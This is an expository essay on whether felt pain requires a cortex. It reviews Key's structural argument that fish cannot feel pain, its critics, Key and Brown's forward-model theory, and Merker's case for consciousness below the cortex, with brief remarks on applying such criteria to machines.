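# Does felt pain require a cortex? The argument about animals and its use in judging AI systems

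## Nociception, felt pain and tests based on brain structure

Neuroscientists and philosophers have long disputed whether felt pain requires a cortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain. The underlying question is what evidence would show that an animal or a machine feels anything when it avoids damage. Animals of almost every kind pull away from things that injure them, and engineers can build robots that do the same. Some researchers look for behaviour that is stronger evidence of feeling, while others look at how the creature is built. The neuroscientist Brian Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, examined the structure of fish brains and concluded that fish cannot feel pain. His opponents include scientists who think that feeling can arise in much older parts of the brain. The dispute has mainly concerned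 animals, but anyone who accepts a test based on structure can also apply it to a computer.

Both camps separate nociception from pain. Nociception is the detection and processing of harmful stimuli, and it can occur without any feeling. Felt pain is the unpleasant experience of harm or apparent harm. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) makes the same distinction. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. It adds that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. Pain in this sense requires phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like for the creature or system to be in a state. Pain, nausea and dread are all felt negative states, which are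 conscious states that are unpleasant for the one who has them.

People with spinal injuries can have nociception without felt pain. When something sharp or hot touches the sole of the foot, circuits in the spinal cord bend the leg away from it. Key notes that people with a complete spinal cord injury still make this movement, although they feel nothing in the leg. According to *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury*, their reflex starts more than 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, compared with about 50 to 70 milliseconds in uninjured people.

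Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023), in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, measured both reflexes and felt pain. They aimed brief pulses of laser heat at the feet and lower legs of 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 people without, at energies that rarely move an uninjured leg. The injured group's muscles responded to roughly 16 to 21 per cent of the pulses, against less than 5 per cent in the uninjured group, but their pain ratings averaged below 5 out of 100, against about 15. None of the six participants with complete injuries reported any pain from the laser, though the reflex figures are for the whole injured group, not those six alone. Three of the six nevertheless had chronic nerve pain below the level of the injury, where they had lost sensation. *Nociception versus Pain*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco,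 gives a similar pair of cases, one of nociception without felt pain and one of pain without nociception: an anaesthetised patient whose heart rate and blood pressure rise during surgery, and a patient who has pain after a stroke.

### Where it hurts and how bad it is

Pain has a sensory side, which includes its location, its strength and whether it burns or stabs, and an unpleasant side. The two usually rise and fall together, but neurologists have known since 1928 that the sensory side can remain without the unpleasant one. That year, Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but hardly reacted when they pricked or struck her. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases of this condition, pain asymbolia, at about 30. In *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*,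 the philosopher Philip Gerrans (2024) discusses these patients alongside people who underwent lobotomy for chronic pain and reported that the pain had the same strength and character as before but no longer troubled them.

Hypnosis can produce a milder version in healthy people. *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* describes an experiment in which Rainville and colleagues hypnotised eight volunteers and suggested that painful heat would feel more or less unpleasant. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness rose or fell with the suggestion, and so did activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner face of each half of the brain. *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia* reports that suggestions about the intensity of pain instead affect the primary somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and its location. Morphine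 also seems to act on the unpleasantness of pain separately from its detection. In *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2024), Oswell and colleagues found that in mice with nerve injuries it reduced behaviour linked to unpleasantness but left detection and reflexes unchanged.

The sensory and unpleasant sides of pain should not be assigned to separate organs. Gerrans argues that the sensory and emotional parts of pain processing depend on each other too closely for that. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* adds a difficult case, a patient who had lost much of the cingulate, the insula (a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain) and the amygdala, all regions that researchers tie to emotion, but who still found pain emotionally meaningful. The two sides are still distinct features of experience, and the unpleasant side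 matters most for questions about suffering. Proof that an animal can locate a pinch precisely would not show that it minds the pinch, since Schilder and Stengel's patient could distinguish the stimuli and did not seem to mind them.

### The parts of the brain in question

In mammals, nociception begins with nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals. They signal to the spinal cord, and several pathways run from there into the brainstem, which connects the cord to the rest of the brain. The top section of the brainstem is the midbrain. Other pathways reach the thalamus, a hub deep in the forebrain that filters signals and passes them to the cortex. Everything below the cortex is called subcortical. Van Strien and Hollmann (2025), in *Pain Perception and Modulation*, assign the sensory side of pain mainly to the somatosensory areas of the cortex and the emotional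 side mainly to the anterior cingulate and the front of the insula. They call this division an oversimplification and find no region that deals only with pain.

Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers. It develops from the pallium, a part of the forebrain that birds and fish also have, though in different forms. Anatomists long described the bird pallium as a collection of cell clusters. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) reviews newer imaging that has revealed layers and columns in the sensory areas of the bird pallium. The nidopallium caudolaterale, a region that does much of what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals, still shows only clusters.

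Fish are harder to compare because their pallium folds outward as the embryo grows, which rearranges its parts. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon* describes several rival schemes for matching those parts to the brains of other vertebrates. In *Sensory maps in the telencephalic pallium of goldfish*, Ocaña, Gómez and colleagues (2026) report that the goldfish pallium has orderly sensory maps like those of the mammalian cortex, in which neighbouring points on the body activate neighbouring points in the brain. Biologists had generally assumed that the fish pallium lacked such maps. The researchers stained the pallium with a dye that tracks the voltage of nerve cells and saw separate patches respond to touch, sound, taste and sight. As they moved the point of touch from head to tail, the centre of activity shifted steadily across the touch patch. A second patch became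 active only when they gave stronger electric shocks to the skin, and they suggest that it helps to process unpleasant inputs. This suggestion about the patch's function does not establish that the goldfish feels anything.

### Behaviour as evidence, and reasons to distrust it

Adult humans can say that something hurts, but researchers studying animals have to choose which behaviour to count as evidence of pain. Vets testing a mammal's nerves pinch a foot and watch whether the leg pulls back and whether the animal turns to look. The leg will pull back even if the spinal cord has been cut higher up. *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups* treats only the turn of the head as a conscious response. Laboratory researchers can also test for a preference that a reflex to a pinch could not produce. In the rodent experiments that *Behavioral assessment of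 pain in rodents* reviews, an animal in continuing pain receives relief in one chamber, and researchers later check whether it prefers that chamber.

Sceptics reply that unconscious processes can produce many of the behaviours taken as signs of pain. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022), the animal welfare scientists Mason and Lavery reviewed the abilities of subjects they presume feel nothing: plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords without a working link to a brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain, including the cortex), and humans unaware of a stimulus. Between them, these subjects withdraw from harm, show apparent emotion, react less after painkillers, learn to associate one stimulus with another and even learn simple actions that bring a reward. Any of these behaviours is therefore only weak evidence of feeling in a fish. Mason and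 Lavery think more promising tests include tasks that need working memory, some kinds of learning through consequences, and methods that let an animal report its own state.

Some items on Mason and Lavery's list deserve more confidence than others. A patient with a spinal injury can report that the leg moved and nothing hurt, but a rat without a cerebrum can't report whether it feels anything. The claim that the rat feels nothing rests on an assumption that mammals need a cerebrum to be conscious. Mason and Lavery state this assumption and acknowledge that some scientists reject it. If the brainstem can produce feeling, what they consider a reflex may be a sign of pain. Part of the case against behavioural evidence therefore depends on a view about brain structure.

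A structural criterion uses how something is built, rather than how it behaves, to judge whether it can feel. This is attractive because nothing can pass the test just by acting as if it feels. But applying the test requires knowing which structures matter, and almost all the evidence for this comes from humans, because they can report what they experience.

### Tissue, wiring or computation

People can state a structural criterion at different levels of abstraction, and the level they choose affects what meets it. Suppose someone tries to identify things that can fly by looking for wings. If a wing must have feathers, pigeons and ostriches pass, but bats, bees and aeroplanes fail. If a wing is a light surface that hinges at the body and beats, bats and bees pass too, but ostriches still pass and aeroplanes still fail. If a wing is anything that generates enough lift to hold the animal or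 machine in the air, aeroplanes pass and ostriches fail.

Some tests for felt pain require a particular kind of brain tissue. The strictest requires a six-layered cortex. Mason and Lavery point out that this excludes birds, reptiles (whose cortex has three layers) and every invertebrate, however complex its behaviour. They ask how anyone knows that felt pain requires six layers.

A criterion can instead specify a pattern of wiring. Key requires distinct sensory areas, maps, layers, columns of cells and strong short- and long-range connections, "or their functionally analogous counterparts". A functional analogue is a different structure that does the same job. Under this wording, Key counts birds as meeting the criterion because separate regions of their pallium act like the layers of a cortex.

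At the level of computation, the criterion specifies only the operations a system must carry out. Key and the philosopher Deborah Brown moved toward this kind of criterion when they proposed identifying the algorithm that subjective experience needs, and then asking which neural structures in which species could execute it. Mason and Lavery think this approach is sensible but extremely hard, because researchers don't yet agree on what consciousness requires even in people. An anatomist can count layers under a microscope, but recognising the right computation requires a theory of which computation subjective experience needs.

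Key and Brown were writing about animals, but a criterion at this level need not mention neurons. The comparison with wings is less helpful here. A computer that calculates the airflow over a wing generates no lift, and the comparison cannot show whether feeling is like lift in this respect or whether carrying out the right computation is enough for feeling.

Any criterion more abstract than a type of tissue assumes some degree of multiple realisation, the thesis that quite different physical structures can produce the same kind of mental state. Birds offer some evidence for it. In experiments that Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe, crows reported whether they had seen a stimulus so faint that they detected it only about half the time. The activity of cells in the nidopallium caudolaterale matched the crow's report, whether or not the stimulus had appeared. If birds are conscious, and if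 their consciousness arises partly in that region, then consciousness does not need layered tissue. Both conditions are open to challenge, and the crows were reporting on sight, which reveals little about pain. The result also concerns different arrangements of neurons, so it gives much less support to the idea that something without neurons could feel.

### Needed in humans, needed in everything

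To show that an animal cannot feel pain, a researcher has to find a necessary condition, one that pain requires, that the animal fails. Showing that it can feel pain takes a sufficient condition, one that guarantees the capacity, that the animal meets. Mason and Lavery call nociceptors necessary but not sufficient for pain. The word "necessary" needs some qualification, because the patient with pain after a stroke shows that a particular episode of pain can occur without any nociception.

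Brain injuries and experiments on people can show, at best, what humans need in order to feel pain. They don't by themselves show what other creatures need, just as the fact that pigeons need feathers to fly doesn't show that bats do. Extending the claim to fish requires the further premise that nothing in a fish performs the function that the cortex performs in humans. Mason and Lavery consider the cerebrum essential to consciousness in mammals and birds, which evolved to have one, but explicitly do not claim that every organism needs one to feel.

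The premise about humans is also open to doubt. Damage to one part of the brain can abolish a function that happens in another, as a blown fuse silences a radio. Conversely, van Strien and Hollmann note that pain often persists despite substantial damage along the routes between thalamus and cortex, which makes it hard to call any single route indispensable. Some scientists doubt that humans need a cortex to feel at all, partly because of children born without most of it.

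Sufficient conditions raise a different problem. Mason and Lavery observe that even if the complete human arrangement guarantees feeling, we can't infer from this whether a system with 95 or 80 per cent of the relevant property feels anything. A goldfish is one of these partial cases, because it has a map of the body but no six-layered cortex.

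## Key's argument that fish cannot feel pain

Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, restated the case he had made in 2014. The paper drew more than 40 published responses, and in one of his replies, *Falsifying the null hypothesis that "fish do not feel pain"* (2016), he acknowledged that they leaned against him. His argument has four premises:

1. In humans, felt pain arises in the cortex.
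2. The cortex can produce it because of certain structural features: distinct sensory regions, maps of the body, layers, columns of cells, and strong local and long-range connections.
3. Structure determines function, so a vertebrate brain that has neither these features nor functional analogues of them cannot produce felt pain.
4. Fish brains have neither.

If all four claims are true, fish cannot feel pain. There are about 30,000 species of fish, and Key admits he is extrapolating from studies of a few ray-finned species.

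### Animals without a forebrain

Fish flee from electric shocks, and they flee less after a dose of morphine. Key argues that neither fact is good evidence of felt pain, and he relies mainly on experiments with animals that had lost the use of the forebrain.

In the formalin test, researchers inject a dilute irritant into a rat's paw. The rat shakes and licks the paw and tries to keep it off the floor. Matthies and Franklin found that rats still did this after surgery had cut the forebrain off from the brainstem. Key thinks the effects of morphine make it very unlikely that rats feel pain in the brainstem, though this result could suggest that they do. Morphine reduced the behaviour in rats whose forebrain was still connected but not in the others. Other researchers reduced it by putting morphine directly into parts of the cortex. Key infers that the drug acts on an experience in the forebrain.

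These results fit equally well with pain being felt in the brainstem. The operated rats show that circuits below the forebrain can drive the licking by themselves, so morphine in the cortex must reduce it by changing the signals that the cortex sends down to those circuits. Those signals could dampen either a reflex or a feeling in the brainstem. The pain may therefore not be felt in the place where morphine acts to reduce the licking.

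Goldfish and tilapia still escape from shocks after researchers remove the forebrain, and they do so about as quickly as intact fish. Fish without a forebrain also dodge a hand net as well as intact fish do. Many can still learn to leave a chamber when a light warns of a coming shock, although they learn more slowly, whereas rats without a cerebrum fail to learn to avoid shocks. Key concludes that fish escape by reflex and that they also learn to link the light with the shock by reflex.

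This defeats the simple argument that a fish must feel pain because it flees, but it is much weaker evidence that fish feel nothing. Someone who thinks the brainstem can support feeling, as the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker does, can say that the operated fish still feels the shock.

Key also cites fish that lose part or all of the tail fin and keep swimming against a current. He argues that they would protect the injury if they were in pain. This is some evidence, though a fish in moving water can hardly rest its tail. In *Brain processes for "good" and "bad" feelings* (2016), the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed a test that does not depend on whether the fish guards a wound. Rats in lasting pain take more opioids than other rats when they have the chance. Panksepp suggested offering fish the same choice, and asked whether Key would change his mind if injured fish took more of the drug.

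### Whether human pain arises in the cortex

Many critics doubted that facts about humans carry over to fish, but the pain researcher Marshall Devor questioned the claims about humans themselves. Brain scans show that many cortical areas become active when something hurts. Devor (2016), in *Where is pain in the brain?*, pointed out that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, becomes active too. Damaging it does not abolish pain and stimulating it does not cause pain, so nobody thinks it produces pain. It uses information about pain to adjust movement, and the cortex may similarly use this information for memory and planning. Haikonen (2016) adds that the cortical areas on Key's list are also active when nothing hurts.

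When surgeons apply current to the cortex of awake patients, the patients see something if it is the visual cortex and hear something if it is the auditory cortex, but they seldom report pain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Theodore Rasmussen evoked pain at about 1 per cent of the sites they tried, although many of the sites they tried lay in areas that scans link to pain. Later teams evoked it at about 10 per cent of sites in the back of the insula. Key replied that Penfield also had trouble evoking complex images such as faces, which patients reported at only 5 per cent of visual sites. Devor answered that nearly all the visual sites produced at least light or patterns. He also considered the suggestion that pain needs several cortical areas to be active at once, but noted that epileptic seizures often spread across the cortex and rarely cause pain.

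Strokes often damage the areas linked to pain in brain scans, but they almost never leave people unable to feel pain, and many cause chronic pain instead. Surgeons have removed the strip of cortex that represents a painful limb, but this brought temporary relief at best. By contrast, damage to the primary visual cortex causes blindness.

Brain damage provides better evidence than stimulation. Devor notes that stimulating the brainstem or thalamus reliably causes pain, but so does stimulating the spinal cord, where neither side thinks pain is felt. A current in any of these places may only send a signal up to wherever pain arises. But even the strokes and operations left most of the cortex intact, so they are evidence against any single area being the seat of pain and don't show that people can feel pain without a cortex.

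Key replies that a network of cortical areas can go on producing pain after losing one or more of them. In response, the philosopher Adam Shriver distinguishes two senses of "necessary". An area is necessary at a particular time if disabling it then would abolish pain then, and necessary at every time if no later rewiring could bring pain back without it. Shriver (2016), in *Cortex necessary for pain*, accepts the weaker claim for some cortical areas and rejects the stronger one. He cites a study in which Starr and colleagues scanned people with damage to the insula on one side. During a long painful stimulus, these people could still report both the sensory and the unpleasant side of the pain, although the scans detected no activity in the insula of either hemisphere. Two other cortical areas were more active than usual, perhaps because they had taken over the insula's function.

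Since the areas that took over were also cortical, the study fits Key's view that only a cortex, or something built like one, can do this. Shriver suggests looking for anything the cortical pain areas allow mammals to do that fish cannot, and he finds nothing. Mammals with damage to the anterior cingulate or insula still show some reactions to harmful stimuli but stop avoiding the places where they received them. Fish, birds and reptiles can all learn to avoid such places.

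Key does not accept avoidance learning as evidence of felt pain. *Designing Brains for Pain* (Key and Brown, 2018) cites experiments on octopuses, which can learn by touch to reject an object that brings a shock. After surgeons removed one group of lobes, an octopus swam away from the shock still holding the object. Key and Brown conclude that pain does not drive the learning. But an octopus that felt the shock and could no longer connect it with the object would behave the same way. The experiment shows that octopuses can react to a shock without learning to reject the object. To support their conclusion, Key and Brown would need to show that octopuses can learn this without feeling pain.

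Another gap in Key's argument is that the features in his second premise mostly serve the sensory side of pain. Maps help to locate a stimulus, and columns help to distinguish one kind from another. Shriver cites a patient who, after damage to the somatosensory cortex, had the unpleasantness of pain without its sensory side. Key finds it hard to defend the idea that a fish's midbrain could produce "discrete feelings of pinprick, heat, cold, scratch, cutting and stabbing". He may be right, but a fish that lacked all of those distinctions could still have a crude feeling, with no clear location, that something is bad.

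### From structure to function

Key supports the second premise by describing how the cortex works. The human cortex has about 200 areas, and many of the sensory ones contain maps. Its layers keep similar cells together so that incoming fibres can reach the right targets. Columns of cells that respond to the same kind of stimulus run across the layers, and long-range connections carry signals back and forth between areas. In one set of experiments, researchers impaired people's awareness of a visual stimulus by using magnetic pulses to disturb the signals returning to the primary visual cortex. In another, mice developed neurological problems when researchers deleted a gene that the cortical layers need to form properly.

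The first result connects one feature, recurrent processing, with experience, but only visual experience. The mice show only that a disordered cortex works badly. Key describes layers as making processing "efficient" and wiring "economical", which are reasons for evolution to favour layers but don't show that feeling requires them.

Researchers have previously mistaken a feature of the adult nervous system for a requirement for feeling pain. Segner (2016), in *Why babies do not feel pain*, recalls that they once took newborns' immature nervous systems, and especially nerve fibres that still lacked their insulating sheath, as evidence that newborns could not feel pain. Doctors routinely operated on babies without adequate pain relief until the late 1980s. More recent work has concluded that babies can feel pain at least from about 35 to 37 weeks of gestation. Newborns have a cortex, so their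 case does not refute Key's first premise. Segner also asks at what point among mammals a cortex becomes too simple for pain.

The third premise, that structure determines function, extends the argument from humans to fish. Key supports it with examples of structures that have the same function across vertebrates, such as the spinal cord circuits that produce the rhythm of walking or swimming. Dinets (2016), in *No cortex, no cry*, mocked the inference by using it to conclude that crickets are deaf because they lack eardrums like ours and that fish cannot move because they have no legs. Key objected that he had never claimed that pain requires a human cortex.

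Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, criticised Key's argument more carefully and thought that both sides had overstated their cases. He pointed out that fish can swim without the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the pallium, whereas damage to the motor cortex paralyses primates. A function can therefore depend on the cortex in one species and on lower regions in another. Key (2016), in *Going beyond just-so stories*, answered that the circuits generating the rhythm of movement are much the same in all vertebrates, and that species differ in how much control higher regions have over them. Dogs and cats with severed spinal cords, for example, can still make walking movements if a harness supports their weight.

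This answer supports Striedter's position more than Key's. It implies that a paralysed primate may still have the circuits that generate movement and have lost only cortical control over them. If pain worked the same way, damage to the cortex could abolish it in humans even though the circuits that generate it lay below the cortex, where fish have them too. To rule this out, Key has to show that the cortex generates pain and does not merely regulate it, and Devor's evidence makes that difficult.

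Key's case is stronger when he asks his critics for a mechanism. Several commentators proposed that the brainstem or midbrain of a fish does what the cortex does in mammals. Key objects that none of them described a circuit that could do it. That is a fair reason to doubt that fish feel pain, but it does not establish that they don't. As Godfrey-Smith (2016) argues, an animal may feel pain even if we don't find in it the neural basis that pain has in another animal. No one can yet explain how activity in the cortex produces feeling, either.

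### Why birds pass and fish fail

Key bases his case for birds partly on the regions of their pallium that stand in for layers. He also cites the column-like units that run across these regions, and the pallium's maps and strong connections. Segner objects that the wulst, a region at the top of the bird forebrain, lacks layers and columns. The newer imaging that Maldarelli and Güntürkün review supports Key on the sensory areas, but not on the nidopallium caudolaterale.

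In his reply to the commentaries, Key added evidence from songbirds. When a mouse or a monkey calls, its motor cortex sends a signal that quietens the auditory cortex, which helps the animal tell its own voice from other sounds. Motor areas of a songbird's pallium send similar signals to its hearing areas. Key also repeats in the reply that only vertebrates with "all" of his features can feel pain, but then says that birds appear to have "some" of them.

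Key's test becomes partly functional once it admits birds, because an anatomist who finds no layers in a brain must then ask whether something else performs the same function. Key still answers that question by examining the wiring. But recognising a substitute for layers requires knowing what layers contribute to feeling, and Key explains only what they contribute to efficient processing. Husband (2017) points out that no study has established the minimal architecture even for complex cognition.

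The same standard has to apply to fish. Key describes the fish pallium as five broad regions without layers, in which sensory information spreads diffusely and forms no maps. Ocaña and colleagues reported such maps in goldfish in 2026, so he is wrong about maps in at least one species. Woodruff had already argued that the fish nervous system, from the peripheral nerves to the pallium, can support conscious pain. The goldfish maps are only one of the features on Key's list, and finding them doesn't show that fish have the others.

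Some parts of the fish midbrain and hindbrain do have layers and column-like modules. Key rules them out because, he says, they lack the necessary long-range and recurrent connections. He adds that fish still startle after losing the tectum, the layered roof of the midbrain, and takes this as evidence that the tectum has no special circuitry for pain. This evidence is weak by his own standards, because if a startle is a reflex and not evidence of pain, the fact that fish still startle cannot show that the tectum played no part in pain.

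### A circuit that predicts its own processing

In a 2018 paper, Key and Brown replaced the list of anatomical features with a computation. They proposed that awareness depends on "observer" networks, which model what other networks in the brain are doing, and argued that molluscs lack them. Key, Zalucki and Brown developed the idea in *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* (2022) and used a smoke alarm to explain it.

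In an ordinary smoke alarm, a detector responds to smoke and triggers a siren, but nothing in the device monitors this process. A second circuit could receive a copy of the detector's signal and learn to predict whether the siren will sound, and a comparator could check that prediction against what the siren does. If the siren failed, the comparator would register an error. Key, Zalucki and Brown treat the accuracy of the predictions as a measure of how "aware" the system is of its own processing. They mean a preconscious awareness, which involves no feeling.

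The circuit they propose for animals has more parts:

1. A processing pathway turns an input, such as a signal from a burned hand, into an output, such as a command to move.
2. A first forward model receives a copy of the input and predicts the pathway's output. It also feeds its prediction into the pathway, which reduces noise and speeds up processing.
3. A comparator measures the difference between the prediction and the real output, and returns this error to the first model so that it can improve.
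4. A second forward model receives the same input together with signals from elsewhere in the brain, and predicts what the first model will predict. It learns from its own errors, steers the first model and can broadcast its predictions widely.

The first model makes a prediction, P₁, of the pathway's output, O. The second model makes a prediction, P₂, of P₁. The two errors are the difference between O and P₁ and the difference between P₁ and P₂.

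In the human brain, Key and his colleagues place the processing pathway in the middle part of the cingulate cortex, the first model in the secondary somatosensory cortex, the second in the back of the insula and the comparator in the front of the insula. They count plants, insects, molluscs and fish among the organisms that most likely lack the circuit. They stress that the circuit is necessary but not sufficient for experience, so finding it in an animal would not show that the animal feels anything.

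This version handles birds better because it does not require any particular inherited brain structure or specify the fine structure of each module. Layers and columns are therefore no longer requirements in themselves, and their absence from the fish pallium is no longer enough to show that fish cannot feel pain. The argument now depends on whether connections in the fish brain can carry out the predictions and comparisons in the right order.

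### What supports the claim of necessity

Some of the support for the theory comes from human anatomy. Key, Zalucki and Brown report that the four regions have suitable connections, become active in the expected order, and produce predictions, comparisons or errors, and that damaging or stimulating them causes sensory deficits. However, two of the four modules are in the insula, and some patients feel pain after extensive damage to the insula on both sides. The theory allows for this because undamaged cortex can learn to take over the function of a lost area. The claim about the computation is therefore compatible with these cases, but this also means that losing the named regions is not a decisive test of it. Even if the human evidence fit the theory perfectly, it would not show whether other animals need the same circuit.

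The rest of the support is an argument that experience requires awareness, that a system is aware of its processing when it can predict the relation between inputs and outputs, and that such predictions require a forward model. The argument depends mostly on the second step. Patients who are unaware of a stimulus do not experience it, but "unaware" there has its everyday meaning, whereas a monitoring circuit in a smoke alarm is aware only in the theory's special sense. Someone could agree that experience requires awareness in the everyday sense but deny that it requires a forward model.

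Key, Zalucki and Brown add a second model because, they argue, an animal that acted on the first alone would ignore competing inputs, probably with catastrophic results. This is a reason to expect animals that control their behaviour well to have a second model, but it does not show that an animal that lacked one or controlled its behaviour badly would feel nothing.

Key and his colleagues also have to answer the objection that multiple realisation leaves no particular structure necessary for feeling. They reply that people can add 23 and 56 by several methods, but every method has to take at least two numbers and return a third. They suggest that quite different brains could likewise share a minimal structure at the right level of abstraction. The reply shows that some structure could be necessary even if multiple realisation is true. But the minimal form of addition follows from what addition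 is, and nobody has a comparable definition of feeling from which to derive two stacked forward models. Key and his colleagues say that finding the right level is an empirical problem.

Key and Brown define pain as an unpleasant feeling, and they conclude that lobotomised patients who report pain that does not bother them are not really in pain. Their account of pain therefore has to explain unpleasantness. Yet every module in their circuit predicts, compares or corrects, and none has the function of making a state unpleasant. They say that the circuit is necessary for all sensory experiences, including unpleasant ones, but they derive this from what a brain needs in order to monitor its sensory processing. They do not show that a creature must monitor itself in this way to feel bad.

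## The case that feeling can arise below the cortex

Key complained that none of his critics had described a circuit in the brainstem that could do what a cortex does. Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) had already proposed one. Merker uses "consciousness" for the state that any experience requires, however simple. A creature that sees or feels something is conscious in this sense, even if it never reflects on the fact.

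Merker's theory starts from the problem that every mobile animal has several needs at once, while food, shelter and mates are seldom in the same place. The animal has to rank its needs, pick a target and choose a movement, and each choice affects the others. For example, the nearest food may be a poor target if the animal is facing the wrong way or short of energy. Merker argues that a brain saves effort by making all three choices together, in an arrangement he calls the selection triangle.

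Merker locates this arrangement mainly in the midbrain. The superior colliculus, the mammalian version of the tectum, contains stacked maps of what the animal sees, hears and touches, and it helps to select targets. The hypothalamus, at the base of the forebrain, and the periaqueductal grey, just beneath the colliculus in the midbrain, supply information about the animal's needs. The substantia nigra, also in the midbrain, passes on the outcome of a competition between possible actions. All of this information converges in the deeper layers of the colliculus. Merker thinks the result is a simulation in which a map of the body sits inside a map of the world, with both centred on a point behind the eyes. He claims that any brain organised this way is conscious, because the arrangement places a subject in the presence of something other than itself.

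Breathing illustrates why only some processes would become conscious. The brainstem controls it automatically while the gases in the blood stay within normal limits. If they move outside those limits, the person feels an overwhelming urge for air. Merker argues that an animal in this state may have to act on its surroundings, by clearing its airway or leaving a pit full of carbon dioxide, so breathing becomes relevant to choosing targets and actions.

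In this theory the cortex enriches experience but is not needed for it. An animal with only the midbrain system might see spots of movement on a flat field, whereas one with a cortex sees a world of solid objects. Merker told his commentators that the contents of adult human consciousness come largely from the cortex and thalamus, and that the midbrain's contribution would probably go unnoticed beside them. He could therefore accept that pain as adult humans know it depends heavily on the cortex. He disagrees with Key about creatures that have lost the cortex or never had one.

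The weakest step in Merker's argument is from integration to experience. The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt accepted that the midbrain might simulate the animal and its surroundings, but saw no reason to conclude that the simulation was conscious. A good method of deciding what to do next need not involve any feeling. Merker therefore needs independent evidence that creatures without a cortex have experiences.

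### Operations on people and animals

In 1954, Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper reviewed about 750 operations for epilepsy. The patients, under only local anaesthesia, kept talking while surgeons removed large pieces of cortex, and none of the removals interrupted consciousness. Penfield and Jasper noted that even losing a whole hemisphere deprives a patient of particular abilities and kinds of information, but not of consciousness. They proposed that a system in the upper brainstem completes the brain's highest level of integration, though they thought it normally worked through the cortex.

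The operations show that people can lose any of several large areas of cortex and stay conscious. But every patient still had a great deal of cortex, so the operations, like the strokes that Devor cites, don't show that people can stay conscious without any.

Penfield and Jasper also studied absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds, stops responding and then carries on as before. These seizures start in both hemispheres at once, and the surgeons never produced the full electrical pattern by stimulating the cortex, so they inferred a source in the upper brainstem. Merker acknowledges later research showing that absence seizures can start in the cortex, although subcortical regions are involved too.

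Experiments on animals come closer to testing the theory, because researchers can remove the whole cortex. Rats that recover from this operation stand, climb, groom, swim, play and defend themselves. They can mate, and females that lost the cortex at birth can raise pups, though not as well as intact mothers. A casual observer would not notice anything wrong with such a rat in an ordinary cage. Cats that lost the cortex in infancy can find their way by sight and touch and learn to choose between two visual patterns in a maze.

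Key says that rats without a cerebrum fail to learn to avoid shocks, but Merker cites work by Huston and Tomaz in which rats that had lost the entire telencephalon, which includes the cortex, still learned in an avoidance test. If Merker is right, Key's contrast between rats and fish fails, though he could still call the rats' learning unconscious.

Panksepp relied instead on experiments with electrical stimulation. Stimulating certain subcortical regions makes mammals act as if angry, afraid or playful, and they will learn to seek or avoid the stimulation. Stimulating the matching regions in people produces corresponding feelings. He concluded that subcortical circuits are enough for emotional experience, at least in mammals. Learning to seek or avoid the stimulation is better evidence of good and bad feelings than a rat's ability to climb normally, because it shows that the animals treat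 the stimulation as something to get or escape. But the people and most of the animals had an intact cortex, so the current could have been sending signals up to it. Panksepp answers this objection by citing studies of animals without a cortex, but those animals could not report a feeling.

### Children born without most of the cortex

In hydranencephaly, a child loses most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth, often after a stroke. Fluid replaces the lost tissue, but the brainstem is usually intact. Doctors have often classified these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unconscious. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues examined four of them at home and judged all four conscious.

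Merker joined an online group for families of children with hydranencephaly, who are missing most of their cortex. He read more than 26,000 messages and spent a week with five of the children. He saw them smile, laugh, cry and arch their backs, and saw adults they knew play with them until their smiles grew into great excitement. Some of the children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys.

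*Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) supplements these observations with a broader survey. Barb Aleman, who founded the support group, surveyed 108 caregivers online from March 2006 to May 2007. Most of the 408 questions were about practical care, but 106 were about behaviour that might bear on consciousness. About 90 people answered a typical question.

| Question | Answers | Yes |
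|---|---|---|
| Does your child feel pain? | 92 | 96% |
| Can your child hear? | 95 | 93% |
| Does your child cry? | 99 | 91% |
| Does your child know you and your immediate family? | 94 | 91% |
| Is your child aware of his or her surroundings? | 97 | 81% |
| Can your child see? | 91 | 31%, with 39% "sometimes" |
| Can your child make choices? | 89 | 27% |
| Does your child use any words meaningfully? | 92 | 14% |
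| Have you ever seen your child turn to, touch or rub a part that hurt? | 90 | 9% |

Aleman and Merker treated an answer as reasonably reliable only if at least three-quarters of the caregivers agreed. From the answers that met this standard, they described a typical child who hears, tells family from strangers, smiles, cries and reacts to pain, but does not use words or act on the place that hurts. They concluded that such a child cannot be in a vegetative state.

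Aleman and Merker also asked about absences, or lapses in responsiveness, and 60 per cent of 101 caregivers said that their child drifted into them. They argue that when such a lapse ends, the child must be returning to consciousness. But the lapse shows only that the child was responsive beforehand, and the two sides dispute whether these children's responsiveness involves experience.

### Other explanations of the children's behaviour

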